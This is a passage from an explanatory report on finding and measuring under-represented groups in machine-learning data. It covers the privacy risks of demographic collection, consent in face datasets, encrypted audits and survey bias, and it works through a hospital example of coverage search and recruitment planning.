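Opponents of collection warn that the state could misuse the data, and there is precedent for this. In 1943 the US Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. They had answered the census under a promise of confidentiality, which wartime legislation later suspended. A future government could likewise abandon a promise to use protected-class data only for a good purpose.

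The Dutch tax authority used applicants' nationality in a model that selected childcare benefit claims for closer checks, and the country's data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million in 2021. The authority had a legitimate reason to hold some nationality data, because entitlement can depend on residence status. The harm came when it could also use that data to decide whom to suspect.

These cases are strong arguments against letting an organisation hold identifiable records on people it has power over, but weaker arguments against an audit file that the decision-makers can't open. Leaving the field out also gives limited protection from a determined government, which can often identify a minority from names, addresses or places of birth.

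The objection to imposed categories applies even if nobody misuses the data. If a mortgage applicant declines to state her race and the lender then records one based on her appearance, she has lost the choice the form appeared to offer. Federal standards classed people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as white until 2024, so nobody could tell from records that followed those standards whether a lender treated them worse than other applicants classed as white. Letting people describe themselves is more respectful, but someone still has to group their descriptions before computing a rate for each group.

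### Consent in diverse face datasets

Face recognition shows both why companies might need more representative data and how collecting it can violate privacy. After studies showed high error rates for darker-skinned women, companies had a good reason to collect more varied faces, but some did it badly. In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of nearly a million photographs from Flickr with measurements of each face. The photographers had chosen licences that allowed re-use, but those licences did not amount to consent from the people photographed. NBC News found that people in the pictures did not know IBM was using them.

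Later that year the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors gathering face scans for Google had sought out people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and paid them with $5 gift cards. The stated aim was to make Google's phones recognise everyone equally well, but the contractors reportedly misled some of the people the project was meant to help about what was being recorded. Google suspended the work.

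Some people would rather facial recognition systems did not identify them, and better consent would not answer this deeper objection. False matches harm people, as when Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020 after software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. More accurate software would make such arrests rarer, but it would also make it easier to track people at a protest.

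Whether more varied training data helps the group depends a lot on whether the police would use the software anyway. If they would, the group is better off with fewer errors. If high error rates keep a city from buying the software, more varied data removes that obstacle, and the people in the photographs may have helped build something they oppose. Developers usually can't know which situation they are in, so they have reason to tell people about the intended use before photographing them.

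According to Osborne Clarke's text, the EU's AI Act bans systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage. It also bans systems that infer an individual's race from biometric data, but makes an exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets. An auditor may need to do such labelling, and the GDPR still applies to the labels.

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI published in 2025, shows that a consent-based alternative is possible. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants agreed to the use of their pictures, were paid and described their own characteristics, and they can withdraw. In tests with the dataset, some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and the researchers traced part of this gap to greater variety in their hairstyles,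 a cause that a count of women and men would not have revealed.

FHIBE is about a hundredth of the size of IBM's collection and is meant for testing models rather than training them. That is a sensible priority, given how little some groups gain from a larger share of the training data. But FHIBE is too small to give precise error rates for small groups. If 1% of participants belong to a group, it has about 20 of them, and an estimate of a true error rate of 10% has a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points.

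Several pictures of one person help less than the same number of pictures of different people. Being able to withdraw makes consent meaningful, but withdrawals could leave even fewer people from underrepresented groups in the data and make results from different years harder to compare.

### Trusted third parties

One compromise is to give the group labels to an outside organisation that has no say in the decisions. The company sends it a code and an outcome for each applicant, and the organisation matches these to the labels and returns only the outcome rates for each group.

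Airbnb uses a version of this to study discrimination by hosts. An outside partner, which has no access to booking outcomes, records the race a host would probably perceive from a guest's first name and profile photograph. In 2021, guests perceived as Black succeeded in booking 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. Perceived race is the right measure here because hosts react to what they see, but it would be a poor measure for a model that isn't given photographs of people.

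The arrangement only works if the outsider is independent and secure, and a single organisation holding labels from many companies would be an attractive target for hackers and governments. Article 4a also bars "other parties" from receiving or accessing the data. The regulation doesn't define the term. It may not cover a contractor that acts only on the company's instructions, but it is more likely to cover an auditor independent enough to be trusted.

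### Encrypted audits

Cryptography can remove the need to trust any single holder. In a simple version, each applicant codes her group as 1 or 0 and splits that number into two random-looking shares that add up to it, ignoring hundreds. She sends one share to each of two servers. Suppose a lender has approved three people, two of them from the group:

| Approved applicant | In the group? | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
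|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Ben | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Carla | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Total, ignoring hundreds | | 24 | 78 |

The servers publish only their totals, 24 and 78. These add up to 102, and dropping the hundreds leaves 2, the number of approved applicants from the group. The numbers on either server alone could equally well belong to anyone. Repeating the calculation for all applicants gives the denominator of the approval rate. In practice, the method needs larger numbers, because a total of 100 people would also show up as 0.

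Employers in Boston have used a related technique to pool pay data by sex and race without showing their payrolls to one another or to the researchers.

Even when encryption protects individual answers, totals can reveal them. If an auditor requests the total with Carla and then without her, the difference reveals her group. The servers therefore have to withhold totals for very few people, limit overlapping requests or add random noise, all of which make small groups harder to study. Combining the data held by the two servers can also reveal everyone's answer, so different organisations should run them. Encryption also doesn't correct inaccurate answers, so the totals are only as reliable as the answers people give.

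### Voluntary surveys

The simplest way to collect protected-class data is to ask people directly, which lets them describe themselves or decline to answer. But those who decline may differ from those who answer. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and then surveys every applicant. Half of the approved applicants in each group reply. Among rejected applicants, 20% reply in group A but only 10% in group B, whose members trust the lender less. The approval rates among respondents are then about 79% for group A and 77% for group B, so the survey shows a gap of about 2 percentage points instead of 20.

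| | Approved, replied | Rejected, replied | Approval rate in the survey | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 80 | 79% | 60% |
| Group B | 200 | 60 | 77% | 40% |

The survey shows a gap of 2 points, but the true gap is 20. A larger survey with the same response rates would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Asking people for their group when they apply, before the decision, keeps the decision from affecting who answers. Mortgage lenders already do this. People who expect to be rejected may still be more reluctant to answer, so the lender should compare approval rates for those who answered and those who didn't, which it can do without knowing anyone's group. A large difference means the survey may misstate the gap between groups, but a small one doesn't prove that the people who answered are representative of their group.

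## Why developers overlook what the data leaves out

Many developers never survey anyone. Some haven't noticed that their data leaves out a group, others suspect it but can't measure the effect, and others know but prioritize something else. These situations call for different remedies. A reminder may help a team that hasn't noticed a gap, but it won't help one that lacks the protected attribute or the money to collect more data.

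### What an overall error rate hides

Suppose a model has an error rate of 2% on a large group, which supplies 95% of the test cases, and 30% on a small group, which supplies the other 5%. Its overall error rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 1.9% + 1.5% = 3.4%

A team that sees only the overall error rate of 3.4% has little reason to look further. The small group accounts for 44% of the errors, but the team can discover this only by sorting the errors by group, which requires data on the protected attribute.

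The overall figure can also steer a team towards the wrong improvement. Suppose the team has time to halve the error rate of one group but not both:

| | Large group | Small group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 2% | 30% | 3.40% |
| Halve the large group's error | 1% | 30% | 2.45% |
| Halve the small group's error | 2% | 15% | 2.65% |
| Test the current model without the small group | 2% | unknown | 2.00% |

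A team that judges a model by its overall score will tend to improve it for the large group. The most worrying case is when the small group is missing from the test records, because this is ordinary practice. Test records usually come from the same source as the training records, so a group missing from one set is also missing from the other. The model then gets its best score without anyone having checked whether it works for the small group.

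### Gaps that nobody has noticed

A gap usually goes unnoticed unless someone thinks of the missing group. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 people who work on machine-learning products. Interviewees often didn't know which groups to consider. The relevant groups depend on the product and can go well beyond race and sex. One interviewee suggested that for software that marks essays, it may matter whether the writer is a native speaker.

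Teams often learned of problems from customers or the press, or when, in one engineer's words, "someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was at least "very" accurate that their teams found serious problems only after releasing a product. Among respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected there might be some.

User testing doesn't reliably fill the gap. A researcher who worked on chatbots described studies with 8 or 10 participants at a time. If a group makes up 5% of users, a random sample of ten has a 60% chance of including none of them.

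Even after a complaint, a team may not know enough to fix the problem. One image-captioning system recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified major celebrities from others. A developer explained that the team couldn't tell which pictures to add to correct this for, say, a celebrity from Taiwan, because nobody on the team knew what all of these people looked like. The same developer said the team had caught another error by trying to anticipate problems when it designed its test set, which revealed that the captioner often labelled female doctors as nurses.

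Developers may overlook gaps in data partly because of how they were taught. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who used AI for purposes such as cancer detection and lending. The practitioners had learned on small, clean datasets and were unprepared to build their own. They also had no good measure of data quality, so they relied on the accuracy of the whole system, which can seem acceptable even when data is missing. Some data problems took two to three years to appear. The study covered all kinds of data faults, including those caused by dust on camera lenses, so it isn't specific evidence about protected classes.

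Interviews can't show how often people miss a gap, since nobody can report what they failed to notice. Two experiments give more direct evidence, though neither tested working AI developers. For *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar showed 769 members of the public the training pictures for a system that recognises emotions. In some versions all the happy faces were white and all the unhappy ones Black, and in others every face was white. Most participants noticed no bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. They generally began to suspect it only when they saw the system make more mistakes on Black faces. A developer whose test set contains only white faces wouldn't see those mistakes.

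Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, studied trained analysts applying for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants analysed data from a made-up trial of a teaching programme. The data dictionary stated that 99 stood for a missing test score, and anyone who overlooked this treated the 99s as real scores and got a false result. The main analysis covered 805 applicants who had already shown that they could run the required regression. When the false result showed the benefit they expected, only 7.6% noticed the missing-score code on the first question it affected.

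Applicants were slightly more likely to notice when the false result was a surprising harm. The estimated difference was 1.4 percentage points, nearly a fifth of the baseline rate, but it was only marginally significant. The preplanned comparison gave a difference of 1.0 point, with a standard error of 1.9. The low baseline rate is the firmer finding, and it gives little reason to expect analysts to spot the "Not Stated" codes in a column of ethnicities. Even if surprise does help, an overall error of 3.4% won't surprise them.

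### Suspected gaps that nobody can measure

A team that has thought of the right group may still have no record of who belongs to it. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations, most of them at technology companies and 80% in the United States. Almost all described access to demographic data as a major barrier. Nearly every company that collected its own data had data on age and gender and often used it to look for bias. Few practitioners had data on race, except in employment, health care and some financial services, so most did not try to test for racial bias. One product manager at a social media company said people asked "Where's race?" after every assessment.

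Sometimes the data exists but the people who build the model can't see it. At some lenders, a compliance team estimates applicants' race, tests each finished model and sends it back if the results look discriminatory. Keeping engineers out of the testing makes it harder for them to game, but they also learn little about why a model failed. Outside auditors and companies that sell models to other businesses had very limited access to sensitive data of any kind.

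Substitutes for missing demographic data often disappointed the people who tried them. A data scientist interviewed by Holstein and colleagues had helped build a tool that guessed job applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but the team found it too unreliable to use. Another interviewee, who worked on educational software, pointed out that a school's overall demographics can mislead because the pupils who use the product may all be in gifted or remedial classes.

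Companies sometimes also choose not to collect the data they would need to measure a gap. Andrus and colleagues heard that some were afraid to find discrimination they had no plan to fix, because the finding could leak or turn up in a lawsuit. Others feared that users who already distrusted them would object to a question about race. Some of these companies began limited data collection after the public criticised them for bias, so these fears had not ruled it out entirely.

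### Models trained on data that nobody downstream has seen

Many teams now start from a model that someone else trained. They can't look for missing groups in its training data, and often they don't know what that data was. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, models are often built from other models through several rounds of further training, merging or compression. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on the site and 95 developers who use such models in their software.

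Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users had traced a model's ancestry further back than its immediate parent. Undocumented original models were among the obstacles that 40% of publishers and 45% of users mentioned. To check which model they were building on, most publishers and many users relied on the labels and descriptions on the site, while 24% of publishers and 15% of users inspected the model itself.

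Hidden bias was one of the top three worries for 32% of publishers but only 20% of users, who worried more about exaggerated performance claims. The respondents may not be typical, because only about 7% of invited publishers and 5% of invited users took part.

Medical AI has a similar division of labour. Hospitals and companies adapt large general-purpose models to particular tasks. *Foundational values for foundation models* (2026) reports that, in its authors' experience, a single centre trains most of these models on a single dataset and leaves fairness to the users, who then generally find consistent biases between groups in what the models have learned. According to research by Widder and Nafus, described in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), engineers elsewhere also tend to place ethical responsibility at some other point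 in the chain.

Developers who can't see the training data can still measure a model's error on each group, as NIST does for face recognition, if they have test cases with group labels. But they can't tell whether missing people caused the error, and they usually can't add those people to the original training set. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) shows that explanations of a model's predictions also become less reliable as they pass from company to company, because a developer with limited access to someone else's model can't probe it as freely as one built in-house.

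### Known gaps that teams leave open

The curators whom Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed knew about representation gaps. All 30 had built at least one dataset that they intended to be fair, and they still left out people they wanted to include:

- *Cost.* One curator offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to label radiology images and still struggled to recruit them.
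- *Scarce sources.* Another found plenty of online pictures from India, Japan and the United States but few from the Middle East or Africa. Collecting new ones might mean hiring local staff and supplying smartphones.
- *Vendors.* Companies that supply labelling staff may refuse to say who the workers are, so a curator can't check whether they come from varied backgrounds.
- *Inherited categories.* Medical data often records gender as one of two options. Some curators thought this wrong but used such categories anyway, for practical reasons.

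To avoid copyright problems, some curators publish the web addresses of pictures instead of the pictures themselves. As links break, a dataset that was balanced on release can become unbalanced, and few funders pay to replace the lost pictures.

Companies leave other gaps open because closing them isn't profitable. One participant described clients who were satisfied with a model that worked for 99% of their customers and asked, "why do I need to care about that last 1%?" Practitioners told Andrus and colleagues that they had to justify requests for better data by predicting gains on the company's performance targets. When they couldn't, the work sometimes stopped. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, 21% said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said none at all.

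Developers also have little career incentive to improve data. Practitioners told Sambasivan and colleagues that new models brought publications, prestige and jobs, while nobody tracked or rewarded improvements to data. More recent interviews suggest that little has changed. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners with projects in 23 countries. These practitioners recognised gaps in data coverage as an early source of unfairness, but their projects often gave fairness a lower priority than model performance, deadlines and unfinished features.

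These studies probably understate the neglect, because people who have never thought about missing groups have little reason to volunteer for an interview about them. Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had already received bad press, and many of their interviewees worked on fairness in their own time. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), a study of recommender systems at large technology companies, also warns that its participants may have been unusually likely to find fairness work rewarding.

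### What dataset pages leave blank

Public records of what developers do are a useful check on what they tell interviewers. Hugging Face gives people who upload datasets a template for describing them, with a section on social impact, biases and other limitations. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined all 24,065 datasets that were on the site in March 2023 and found that only 30.9% had any description. But the described datasets accounted for 95% of downloads, so most of the others were rarely downloaded.

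Descriptions of popular datasets give little space to impact, biases and limitations. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had something in every main section of the template, but the section on these topics made up only 2.1% of the words. A separate analysis, *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), found content in that section for 9% of dataset descriptions. Only 18% identified who had produced the original data, and 12% identified who had labelled it.

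A short section on a dataset's page doesn't prove that its author ignored the subject, because a gap can be described in a few words, such as "nearly all speakers are men", while a list of data fields takes many. But a developer who wants to know which groups the dataset leaves out usually won't find the answer on the page, and has to count people or guess.

Developers may leave documentation incomplete more because of time pressure than secrecy. About 65% of the model publishers surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues said that time pressure often or always kept them from documenting a model fully, while 10% to 13% said this of proprietary details or competition. People who give their models away are probably less secretive than companies that sell them, so these figures may not apply to commercial products.

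### The same few datasets

Reusing a dataset spreads its gaps. In the data collected by Yang and colleagues, 82 datasets, about 0.3% of the total, received 80% of the downloads. Downloads are a rough measure of use, but reuse also appears in research papers. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) looked at 204 papers that used open data on students and learning. Of the 172 datasets in those papers, 116 (67.4%) had already been published elsewhere.

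Reusing a dataset saves money and lets researchers test methods on the same examples, which a fair comparison requires. But someone who downloads a finished dataset usually can't add a missing group or ask the people in it for their ethnicity.

Developers who reuse a dataset can also lose sight of the people it describes. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reports that developers have used *Pima Indians Diabetes*, a set of medical records from a Native American community, thousands of times as a practice problem. The dataset represents members of that community about as well as any dataset could, yet taking part in the research had not significantly reduced diabetes or obesity among them. Most people who train a model on these records are learning to program and don't plan to treat patients.

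### Would different programmers notice more?

A common explanation for neglected groups is that too few of their members work in AI. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested this in a randomised experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Most were taking a university course, and 60 were freelancers. Each engineer had to predict people's scores on a maths test from biographical details of the kind found on a job application. The experiment's registration (*Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019) describes four conditions:

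| Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|
| Representative sample | None |
| Convenience sample, with selection bias against women | None |
| The same convenience sample | A reminder that the data may be biased |
| The same convenience sample | The reminder and a plain guide to correcting the bias |

The engineers then applied their models to 20,000 new people from a representative sample. The researchers found that biased predictions came mostly from the biased training data. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs.

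The result is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which a more diverse team automatically writes fairer code, but it is much weaker evidence about who notices when people are missing from the data. Only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) adds that the engineers worked alone, and that the researchers had already chosen the task, the features and the measure of success and had disguised the features' names. Personal experience should matter most when a team decides whose data to collect and whom to test on, and these engineers made neither decision.

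Two other findings lend some support to mixed teams. Men's prediction errors tended to resemble other men's, so averaging a man's model with a woman's gave better predictions than averaging two men's. In the experiments with emotional faces, Black participants were more likely than white participants to see racial bias, though often only when the unhappy faces were Black. However, nobody in these experiments was choosing data for a real product.

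### Awareness, incentives, law and tools

Cowgill and colleagues also tested whether reminding engineers of the problem is enough. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias, but most didn't understand it, and they wrote worse programs than engineers who received only the reminder. Many engineers who knew about the problem still didn't correct it, so lack of awareness can't be the whole explanation.

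The experiment also suggests that incentives matter. The researchers randomly varied the rewards for accuracy, and engineers with representative data responded more strongly to them. Those engineers also worked longer, and together these two differences accounted for a third of the benefit of better data. This suggests that poor data discourages effort, so a team whose data has gaps may also try less hard to build a good model. However, the rewards were for overall accuracy on a representative sample, and few companies have such a sample.

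Face-analysis software improved after *Gender Shades* was published, which is consistent with the view that companies act once their neglect becomes embarrassing. However, a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

Evidence that legal caution limits data collection is mostly testimony, but it is consistent with the data organisations hold. The companies in the interviews by Andrus and colleagues usually lacked data on race but had data on age and gender, which are not among the GDPR's special categories. American lenders record race for mortgages but generally not for car loans. The make-up of teams and a shortage of time do not explain this pattern well. Caution also goes further than the law requires, since some companies began collecting data under public pressure.

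Andrus and colleagues listed six widely available fairness toolkits, including ones from Microsoft, IBM, Google and LinkedIn. All six required demographic data, which anyone can check by reading the software. This requirement makes them unsuitable for many of the teams that need them, but better tools would not necessarily end the neglect. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, 70% of those asked said that a tool for auditing without individual demographic data would be at least very useful. Such a tool would help a team that wants to look for gaps but lacks demographic labels, though it wouldn't help much if the company's lawyers would rather not know what the team might find.

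## Auditing tables of data by counting and coverage search

A team that does want to know whom its data leaves out can learn a lot by counting, before it trains a model. An audit of a table can follow this order:

1. Name the population that the model will serve.
2. Choose the groups and combinations to check.
3. Compare each group's count with its share of the population.
4. Check whether some groups have more missing values than others.
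5. Search for combinations with too few people.
6. Check the labels for bias and the other fields for proxies.

The order of the steps matters because some software for step 5 deletes incomplete records before it starts. A team that skips step 4 may not notice which group lost the most records.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model on the adults of its region and has 1,000 patient records. The population is the region's adults and not the hospital's past patients, because a comparison with past patients would hide anyone who never got an appointment. The hospital decides to check sex, race and age. The counts are invented:

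| | Women 18–39 | Women 40–64 | Women 65+ | Men 18–39 | Men 40–64 | Men 65+ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 100 | 130 | 85 | 95 | 115 | 70 | 595 |
| Black | 45 | 50 | 18 | 38 | 41 | 31 | 223 |
| Asian | 40 | 34 | 8 | 36 | 31 | 9 | 158 |
| Native American | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 24 |

### Comparing counts with a reference

The simplest measure needs no outside data:

representation rate = count of the smallest group / count of the largest group

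For sex the rate is 479 / 521 = 0.92, and for race it is 24 / 595 = 0.04. Shahbazi and colleagues point out that a table of 1,000 people needs at least 445 of the rarer sex to meet a required rate of 0.8. Because the measure compares groups with each other, a faithful sample of an uneven population scores low. If the region's adults are 56% white and 4% Native American, a sample with exactly those shares would have a rate of only 0.07.

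To find out whether the hospital's data is more uneven than the region, the auditor needs a reference such as a census. If a group's share of the reference population is q and the table has n records, then

representation ratio = (group's count / n) / q

standard error of the count = √(n × q × (1 − q))

| Group | Reference share | Expected | Actual | Ratio | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
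| White | 56% | 560 | 595 | 1.06 | +2.2 |
| Black | 24% | 240 | 223 | 0.93 | −1.3 |
| Asian | 16% | 160 | 158 | 0.99 | −0.2 |
| Native American | 4% | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | −2.6 |

The table has 17 fewer Black patients and 16 fewer Native American patients than expected. Chance could easily produce the shortfall of Black patients but would rarely produce the shortfall of Native American patients. The calculation treats the records as independent draws from the region, so it understates the uncertainty if some patients appear several times. If the reference is a sample survey, the auditor should also include its error by taking the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

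Some auditors want one number for the whole table. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, propose

index = 1 − ½ × (sum over groups of |share in the data − share in the reference|)

The hospital scores 0.965 on race, but the index is poor at detecting when small groups are missing. If white patients replaced all 24 Native American patients, the score would still be 0.94, well inside the range that Hadfield and Konya label "excellent".

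The index can also look worse than it should when there are many groups, so comparing it with the best achievable score is more useful than reading it alone. Hadfield and Konya divided the world's people into 2,699 groups by country, sex and age. Even the best possible sample of 1,000 people scores only about 0.79, because it can't include someone from each group. Seven rounds of an online survey about AI, with roughly 1,000 people each, averaged 0.34, or 43% of the achievable score.

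They recommend reporting a second figure, the effective sample size, which is the size of a perfectly proportional sample that would be as precise after weighting. If p is a group's share of the data, and no group is empty,

effective sample size = n / (sum over groups of q² / p)

The hospital's 1,000 records count as 986 by this measure. The survey's rounds, which averaged 1,075 people, counted as 189. Both figures describe estimates for the whole population, so the hospital can't use them to judge whether 24 Native American patients are enough for a model or a test.

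### Looking for the largest difference among all combinations

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, compare a dataset with a reference across every combination of attributes and report the one whose share differs most:

maximum subgroup discrepancy = largest |share in the data − share in the reference|

One method turns the search into an optimisation problem, so the computer doesn't have to list every group. Matilla, Němeček and colleagues (2025) released it as free software, *humancompatible.detect*, which accepts two tables and returns a readable rule, such as men aged 18 to 25. Both tables must have the same columns, so the auditor needs individual census records, not just a census office's published totals for each race.

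The method needs far fewer records than older ways of comparing two datasets, since the number required grows in proportion to the number of attributes and not exponentially. The guarantee is still loose. With 95% confidence, the true discrepancy exceeds the measured one by no more than

4 × √((2 × number of yes-or-no attributes + 4.4) / (2 × records in the smaller table))

For ten attributes and 100,000 records, this comes to 4.4 percentage points. The real error will usually be smaller, but a group that makes up 1% of the population could disappear from the data without changing any share by more than one point, so the method can easily miss its absence. The method is better suited to finding the biggest distortion in a dataset.

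### Missing values by group

The hospital should next compute the share of blanks in every field for every group, including the label. Suppose a kidney test result is missing for 67 of the 223 Black patients (30%) and 119 of the 595 white patients (20%). The standard error of the difference is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 223 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 595) ≈ 0.035

The 10-point gap is almost three times that, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the hospital deletes incomplete records, it keeps 156 Black patients, and its earlier comparison with the census no longer describes the data it will train on. The software by Matilla and colleagues deletes incomplete records by default, so the auditor should run this check first and repeat the counts afterwards.

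When the race field itself has blanks, the auditor needs to report a group's count as a range. If the file has another 50 patients whose race nobody recorded, the number of Native American patients is between 24 and 74, and the auditor can't tell whether it reaches a minimum of 30. It helps to treat "unknown" as a separate value and compare those 50 patients with the rest on age, sex and outcome. Codes such as "Not Stated" count as blanks.

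### Searching for uncovered combinations

A table can have plenty of women, plenty of Black patients and plenty of people over 65 but few older Black women. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, worked out how to find such gaps without counting every combination. Their method uses three definitions:

- A *pattern* fixes the value of some fields and leaves the others open. "Black women" fixes race and sex and leaves age open.
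- A pattern is *uncovered* if fewer records match it than a minimum count, which the auditor chooses. The hospital chooses 30.
- A *maximal uncovered pattern* falls short of the minimum while every more general pattern reaches it.

Each field can take any of its values or stay open, so the hospital's table has

(2 + 1) × (4 + 1) × (3 + 1) = 60 patterns

One pattern leaves everything open and matches all 1,000 patients. Nine fix one field, 26 fix two, and 24 fix all three.

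The search relies on the fact that a group can't be larger than a broader group that contains it. Since there are only 24 Native American patients, the 11 narrower patterns, such as Native American men over 65, must all fall short of 30 as well. The search doesn't need to count them, and listing them would only make the report longer.

The hospital's table has 16 uncovered patterns, but three are enough to describe them all:

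| Maximal uncovered pattern | Count | Smallest group one step broader | Narrower patterns that also fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native American | 24 | Everyone (1,000) | 11 |
| Asian, 65+ | 17 | Asian (158) | 2 |
| Black women, 65+ | 18 | Black, 65+ (49) | none |

There are only 8 Asian women over 65, but they don't get a line of their own because "Asian, 65+" already includes them.

A top-down search starts with everyone and fixes one field at a time. When it finds too few Native American patients, it skips all 11 narrower patterns within that group. It also skips the two patterns below "Asian, 65+", so it counts 47 patterns instead of 60. The reduction is small here but grows quickly with the number of fields.

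A bottom-up search begins by counting the 24 full combinations in one pass through the records. It adds these counts to get the sizes of broader groups, so there are 4 + 5 + 2 = 11 Native American women. The search moves to broader groups only from combinations below the minimum of 30, because once a group reaches 30, every broader group that contains it does too. A pattern below the minimum is maximal if all the patterns one step broader reach the minimum.

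Top-down search is faster when the gaps are broad, since it finds them early and can skip everything below them. Bottom-up search is faster when nearly every combination has enough people, but it slows down when fields have many values, because the bottom layer then has many more combinations. In a catalogue of diamonds with seven fields, that layer had more than 100,000 combinations, compared with 128 for seven yes-or-no fields.

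Asudeh and colleagues also built a hybrid called DeepDiver. It follows one path down until it hits an uncovered pattern, then climbs through uncovered patterns until it reaches a maximal one. In the hospital's table, it might go from everyone to women to Native American women (11), then climb to Native American patients (24). It can then rule out everything broader or narrower than this pattern and start again elsewhere. DeepDiver was generally the fastest of the three searches. All three finished in under 100 seconds on up to a million Airbnb listings with 15 yes-or-no fields, which allow about 14 million patterns.

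No method can be fast on every table, because the number of maximal uncovered patterns it must list can be very large. In the researchers' construction, a table with 20 records and 20 yes-or-no fields has 184,776 of them.

### What the search found in criminal records

Asudeh and colleagues tried the search on COMPAS, a set of American criminal justice records that other researchers have used to study bias. They used records for 6,889 people and four fields: sex, age, race and marital status. With a minimum of only 10 people, every individual value had enough, so checking one field at a time would have found nothing wrong. The search found 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which involved just two fields. For instance, the data included two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended more than once.

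To see whether such gaps matter, the researchers trained a model on the four demographic fields, varying the number of Hispanic women in the training data. When the training data included none, the model was right about fewer than half of the Hispanic women in the test set. Its accuracy on them improved as the training data included more, with smaller gains after about 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76% throughout, so it would not have revealed the problem.

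The test set had only 20 Hispanic women, so one changed prediction changes the accuracy for that group by 5 points, and the apparent turning point at 40 is weak evidence for any particular minimum. The model also had little information besides demographic fields. Ceccon and colleagues removed every African American defendant from a version of the same data and saw almost no change in the equal opportunity gap, but their models also used details such as prior offences. A coverage search can find groups with few examples, but whether the model fails on those groups depends on what it can learn from everyone else.

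Tools that search a finished model's errors can answer that second question. Shahbazi and colleagues describe one, SliceFinder, which looks for large groups on which the model's loss is much higher than on the remaining records and tests whether chance could explain the difference. But it needs test cases from the group, so it can't replace the count.

### Deciding whom to recruit

Filling the gaps one at a time wastes effort, because one new person can help to fill several. Suppose the hospital wants at least 30 people in every combination of two fields. Six combinations fall short:

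| Combination | Current count | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Native American women | 11 | 19 |
| Native American men | 13 | 17 |
| Native American, 18–39 | 9 | 21 |
| Native American, 40–64 | 11 | 19 |
| Native American, 65+ | 4 | 26 |
| Asian, 65+ | 17 | 13 |

The shortfalls add up to 115, but each Native American recruit counts towards both a sex and an age band. So 66 of them are enough to fill the age bands (21 + 19 + 26) and the shortfalls by sex, as long as at least 19 are women and 17 are men. Adding 13 older Asian patients brings the total to 79.

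It would be a mistake to recruit only for the maximal uncovered patterns. Six more Native American patients would bring that group to 30, but the pairs within it would still fall short. Asudeh and colleagues therefore ask the user how many fields deep the coverage should go, then list every uncovered pattern at that depth. The choice has a large effect on cost:

| Minimum of 30 people in | New patients needed |
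|---|---|
| Every single group | 6 |
| Every combination of two fields | 79 |
| Every combination of three fields | 211 |

Finding the shortest possible list is the hitting set problem, which is computationally hard. Asudeh and colleagues use a greedy method that repeatedly picks the kind of person who matches the most remaining gaps, until none are left. The list may not be the shortest, but there is a mathematical limit on how much longer it can be. For the hospital, the method could return four kinds of people: a Native American woman aged 18 to 39, a Native American man aged 40 to 64, a Native American person over 65 and an Asian person over 65. The method doesn't calculate how many of each to recruit, so the hospital still has to do the arithmetic above.

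An expert also has to rule out impossible or irrelevant combinations, such as pregnant men in a dataset that records sex at birth. For the criminal records, the researchers excluded people of unknown marital status and people under 20 who weren't single. The method then listed five kinds of people to add to the data, including widowed Hispanic people between 20 and 40.

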